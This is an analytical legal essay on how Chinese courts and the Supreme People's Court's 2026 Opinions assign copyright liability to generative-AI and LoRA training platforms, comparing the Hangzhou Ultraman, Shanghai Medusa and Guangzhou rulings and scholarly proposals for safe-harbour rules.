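| Hangzhou, hallucination (December 2025) | General-purpose chatbot | Ordinary fault liability, outside copyright | Prominent notices, retrieval-augmented generation | Claim for RMB 9,999 dismissed |

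The best explanation for the two LoRA platforms' different outcomes is what their staff could see and what precautions they had taken before anyone sued. Shuimu had a very famous character on its homepage and under the heading "IP Works". Medusa is less widely known, and her name has other meanings. The contrast is incomplete, because the Shanghai platform had an "anime zone" and the owner alleged that it recommended infringing models. Li and colleagues note that the Jinshan judgment is not public, so it is unclear how the courts dealt with that allegation. Still, an anime zone is a weaker warning sign than a category for owned franchises, because a drawing in anime style may well show the user's own character.

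The Shanghai platform also had a reporting function and a review process in place beforehand, while Shuimu had no prominent complaint channel and had told users that it would not review their content. The companies' later conduct explains much less of the difference in outcomes. According to the report in the OECD collection, the Shanghai operator removed the Medusa models and updated its keyword filter once it received the court complaint. Shuimu also blocked content after learning of the lawsuit. The Shanghai courts treated the operator's response as prompt compliance, but the Hangzhou court treated Shuimu's as evidence that it could have acted sooner. Profit counted against Shuimu, but it does not explain the outcomes well either. The Shanghai courts' reported reasons do not mention the operator's earnings, even though Li was selling models on its platform.

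The courts in both cities required fault, but they differed on how offering LoRA training affects liability. The Hangzhou court counted the stable output of a published model against Shuimu, while the Shanghai appeal court emphasised the lawful uses of the service and the operator's inability to foresee Li's conduct. 赵 and 阮 conclude from the Shanghai case that supplying the computing power for training does not affect a platform's liability, and that the rules for older network services apply almost unchanged.

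This disagreement probably did not decide either case. Shuimu would most likely have lost because of its homepage alone, and the Shanghai courts could have accepted that LoRA output is predictable and still found that nobody had reason to notice Medusa. The disagreement would matter if a platform had a good complaint system and a user trained a model of a famous character that never appeared on a prominent page.

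The Shanghai and Guangzhou rulings differ more sharply on the law. The owner of Medusa, like the plaintiff in Guangzhou, sued over reproduction, and in both cases the platform's system generated the pictures. But the Shanghai courts treated the user as the infringer and the platform as a service provider. The user's role in selecting the images and training the models may justify that. If so, a platform that lets users train their own models could be safer from a claim of direct infringement than a site that only responds to the prompt "Ultraman", even though training a model gives users a much more reliable way to copy a character.

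## What authority the framework has and what it asks of platforms

The framework comes from a trial court, so its authority depends partly on what happened on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332. Xinchuanghua had won at trial but appealed, mainly because the trial court had rejected its unfair-competition claim.

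### What the appeal court reviewed

Xiong notes that the appeal court fully accepted the result of the first trial, but that does not mean it tested the reasoning. A Chinese appeal court examines the facts and law relevant to the appellant's requests, and Xinchuanghua had no reason to attack a finding of aiding infringement in its own favour. Shuimu had a reason to contest the duty-of-care framework but seems not to have done so. In Hogan Lovells' account, most of the appeal court's reasoning concerns unfair competition. The framework's weakest step, the finding on direct profit, probably received little scrutiny.

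Xinchuanghua argued that Shuimu offered its users targeted training on Ultraman. The appeal court disagreed, because the service produced Ultraman models and pictures only when particular users supplied Ultraman material. It also found too little evidence that Shuimu had meant to breach good faith or business ethics, or to gain an improper advantage. Hogan Lovells reports no ruling on whether training on copyrighted pictures is itself lawful, so the appeal added no support to the trial court's remark that training may be fair use.

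The trial court treated the measures Shuimu took after the lawsuit as proof that the company could have acted sooner, while the appeal court treated them as a sign of good faith. Both readings can be right, since a company may neglect a problem without intending to compete unfairly. The appeal court's reading gives a platform facing a lawsuit some reason to improve its controls at once, but Shuimu was still liable for its earlier neglect.

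The court also described what it expects of a platform: reasonable terms of use, user guides and effective monitoring, so that it can promptly identify and remove potentially infringing content. "Monitoring" sounds more demanding than the trial court's position that a platform has no automatic duty to review uploads. But the appeal court was discussing unfair competition, so the passage is weak authority for a heavier duty in copyright. On fault, it stressed the need to balance copyright protection against innovation in AI, and apparently held that courts should not simply apply the safe harbour and its exceptions. (Hogan Lovells' English sentence seems to lack the "not".)

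### The weight of one judgment in other courts

Chinese courts decide cases under statutes and formal interpretations, and earlier judgments do not bind them as precedents do in common-law countries. Higher courts publish "typical cases" to guide lower ones, but China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that these are not binding either. A typical case selected by a local court carries less authority than one selected by the Supreme People's Court.

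Trial courts in Hangzhou have a practical reason to follow the Intermediate Court, which hears appeals from them. Courts in other cities need to follow its reasoning only if it persuades them, and the Shanghai courts gave more weight to a similar platform's lawful uses in the Medusa case. The Hangzhou Internet Court will also have little chance to refine its own framework, because internet courts no longer hear AI copyright cases as of 1 November 2025 (China IP Law Update, *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction*, 2025).

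### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance in its 24-article Opinions on AI disputes (Fa Fa [2026] No. 10). In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao describes the Opinions as a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law but creates no new law. The Opinions have considerable practical authority, but the 2012 Provisions are a formal judicial interpretation and remain in force. A court judging a platform like Shuimu's would therefore still need articles 8 and 9 of the Provisions.

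Article 3 makes fault the general basis of liability for harm done with AI, unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 12 covers AI-generated content that infringes copyright. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's third civil division, said that nobody escapes liability merely because an AI system generated the content. Liability should match each party's control and duty of care.

The factors in article 12 overlap heavily with those of the Hangzhou court, as a Supreme People's Court summary of the article shows:

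| Hangzhou court, 2024 | Article 12, 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the service | Service type and industry characteristics | Close match |
| Profit model | Profit | Close match |
| Measures against infringement | Necessary measures taken | Close match |
| Users supplied the pictures and decided to publish (a reason for finding no direct infringement) | Source of training data and each party's participation | Now express factors in deciding liability |
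| Fame of the work and obviousness of the infringement | Not named | Still relevant under the 2012 Provisions |
| Possible consequences of generative AI, including stable output | Not named | Article 3 mentions potential risks and their reach |

Both lists resemble article 9 of the 2012 Provisions and may derive from it, so the overlap does not show that the Supreme People's Court adopted the Hangzhou test. According to the Supreme People's Court's account of the drafting, the drafters studied rulings in the national case database and consulted local courts. The account mentions the Hangzhou chatbot case but not Ultraman.

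The new factor, the source of the training data, could change how courts compare platforms. On a LoRA platform, users supply the pictures of the character, which counts in the operator's favour. On a site whose model can already draw Ultraman from a prompt, someone further up the supply chain probably put pictures of him in the training data. The factor therefore tends to favour a LoRA platform over a simple image-generation site.

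Article 12 omits fame and obviousness, but its list is open-ended, so courts can still consider them. According to the same drafting account, the court's Judicial Committee, its highest decision-making body, discussed plain infringement when it reviewed the draft. It said that companies cannot take profits without responsibility, and that courts may still apply article 1197 of the Civil Code. Chinese lawyers call the rule in that article the "red flag" principle because it applies when an infringement is as conspicuous as a red flag, as with Ultraman on Shuimu's homepage.

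#### Who has to prove what

Under the Opinions, a copyright owner suing a developer or provider must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. Li Jian said at the Supreme People's Court's press conference that the reason for this rule is that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), a news report on the Opinions, reports that Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls the rule the most important breakthrough because it lets courts see inside an AI "black box".

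The rule would have added little to the Ultraman case, where nobody disputed that users had supplied the training pictures. In *规则转译*, the legal scholar Sun Haoliang (2026) describes a more general rule that would have been more useful. If a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. An owner could use this rule to find out how pictures reached a homepage, and whether staff or an algorithm chose them. Those records are directly relevant to what the platform should have known.

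#### Free open-source software

The Opinions treat open-source developers more leniently. Courts should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer supplies code modules for AI software free of charge and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find it not liable when someone else uses them to infringe. The drafters reason in their published commentary, as 安 reports it, that such developers make no money from licensing and generally cannot control what others do with their code.

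The Hangzhou court similarly distinguished Shuimu from the developers of the open-source models it had adapted. The exemption would not have helped Shuimu, which ran a commercial service and could remove what its users published. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free LoRA file, because the file contains model weights and the exemption refers to code modules. Even if a court extended it to weights, the court would have little reason to be lenient toward a user who trained a model to reproduce Ultraman.

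In *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (孙, 2026), Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, welcomes the exemption because it gives developers a clear rule of conduct, which is to disclose the functions and risks beforehand. That description fits the rule for free modules, but the court still has to weigh several factors for other open-source software.

#### Notices about personality rights

Article 7 has a separate rule for content that harms personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. A provider is liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly take necessary measures, such as to stop generating the content. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the sender's true identity. Sun points out that the notice does not need a web address, since the harmful content may not exist anywhere until the system generates it. If a user maliciously induced the output, the necessary measures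 may include blocking the prompts.

Zhao Jingwu reads article 7 as making a provider liable only if it fails to act in time. This reading is too generous to providers, given the Judicial Committee's view of article 1197. Relying on it in a copyright case would be even riskier for an image platform, because article 12 covers copyright separately and does not make notice a condition of liability. Article 7 may still influence what copyright courts accept as a necessary measure. Blocking a prompt, unlike deleting one picture, can stop new copies of a character.

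#### Questions left open

The Opinions do not settle whether AI-generated content can be a copyright work, or whether training a model on other people's works without permission is lawful. According to the drafters' commentary, one side compared training to human learning and argued that licensing vast numbers of works from scattered owners would cost too much. The other side answered that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair-use provisions do not cover training.

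The Hangzhou court's remark that training may be fair use therefore has no national endorsement, and a platform should not treat it as permission to train.

The drafters plan to give guidance on the open questions through reference cases and answers to judges' queries, and to make firmer rules later. The Opinions also encourage higher courts to take over cases that could establish a rule. Legislation or regulation may come first. MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026) reports that the copyright regulator has made training data and generative AI priorities in its new five-year plan.

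### How much to ask of a platform

#### Safe harbour by analogy

Xiong argues that the safe harbour should apply by analogy because similar services should receive similar treatment and courts already have years of experience with hosting and search. He points out that American courts fitted file-sharing, shopping and video sites into the existing hosting category. The European Union placed heavier duties on large content-sharing services in 2019, but it too built on that category and kept the ban on general monitoring. Xiong thinks a wholly new regime would be premature and that heavy filtering duties would hurt small companies most.

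The drafters of the Opinions also thought infringement through generative AI was similar enough to older online infringement to justify the analogy. Not all scholars agree. 中南财经政法大学知识产权研究中心's *Nanhu Intellectual Property News* (2026) lists an article whose title rejects applying network-infringement rules to generative-AI services.

Even under this analogy, Xiong would find that a platform should have known of the infringement if it steered users towards infringing prompts. A homepage section offering models of famous characters comes close to doing so, so his approach could well have led to the same result in the Ultraman case.

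His proposal to require changes to a model's parameters only once a prompt stably reproduces a work also follows from what a platform can foresee, since by then it can expect the prompt to produce another copy. Courts would need a way to decide what counts as stable, and they could start with the Opinions' rules on AI-generated evidence. Under those rules, Sun explains, judges should consider how the prompt was worded and whether repeated tests give consistent results.

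Xiong proposes that, after receiving a notice, platforms label the disputed content and give users an effective way to object. A label does little for the owner of Ultraman if the picture stays online. The objection process is the better proposal for a LoRA platform, because some users will own the characters they train on and could lose legitimate models to a mistaken complaint.

#### A two-stage safe harbour

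In *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) propose a new safe harbour with separate conditions for training and output. At the training stage, a provider could use works without permission and would not have to make the model unlearn them. In return, it would have to disclose information about its training, respect owners who have reserved their rights, avoid profiting directly and pay collective compensation.

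At the output stage, the provider would have to run a complaint system, remove duplicate works from its data, reduce overfitting, disrupt malicious prompting and filter for particular works when their owners ask. An overfitted model has learned its training examples so closely that it tends to reproduce them. Huang and Yang argue that clear conditions would encourage prevention and spread the risk sensibly between providers and owners.

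The proposal has the advantage of telling a company beforehand what it must do, but it suits the developer of a general model better than a platform like Shuimu's. A LoRA model of Ultraman is useful to its maker because it stays close to its training examples, so an order to reduce overfitting would largely defeat its purpose. The complaint system and filtering on request would be easier to apply to such a platform. The training stage would need legislation, since the Supreme People's Court has declined to settle whether such training is lawful.

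#### Predictability and control

A test with many factors and no fixed weights is hard to apply in advance. A small company cannot easily tell whether a good complaint system will make up for a profitable business model. Xiong himself accepts that there can be no objective standard for how much prevention a platform owes, and says most disputes arise over this question.

The usual reply is that a party's duty should depend on its control. Li Jian proposes this principle, and Hogan Lovells likewise suggests adjusting the duty to a platform's ability to manage information. The principle is a convincing way to decide who should act.

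Control is a better guide to who owes a duty than to how much that party must do. Shuimu and the Shanghai platform could both remove models from their sites, yet only Shuimu was liable. Decisions would be easier to predict if courts used control to identify who owes a duty, and then asked what that party could see and what it did about it. Article 12 would be clearer if it named obviousness as a factor.

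### What a platform has to do

The firmest duty comes from the Civil Code, which requires platforms to act promptly on a valid notice. For a LoRA platform, this means removing the published model as well as the pictures, as the Hangzhou court ordered.

A platform also needs a complaint channel that owners can find. The copyright courts in all three cities gave weight to this, but none required a particular design or response time. A button on every model page is a sensible choice, since it worked in Shanghai and costs little.

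Platform staff should check the homepage, recommendations and featured categories for famous characters. The Hangzhou judgment does not expressly order such checks, but a platform that skips them risks the same finding that it should have known about the infringement. A platform need not inspect every upload in advance, although a review before release helped the Shanghai platform. A court can order keyword blocking, as happened in Guangzhou. On a LoRA platform, blocking is most clearly justified once a complaint has identified the character.

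Other precautions are so far only lawyers' advice. Zhao recommends that companies document where their training data came from and how they developed their models, because a court may later ask for the evidence. She adds that safeguards, technical records and responses to complaints could all affect liability. None of the copyright rulings discussed here made a platform liable merely for poor records, but the Opinions' rules on evidence are a good reason to follow the advice. A LoRA platform would benefit from recording who uploaded the training pictures, when a model became public, how it reached a featured page and when staff dealt with complaints about it.
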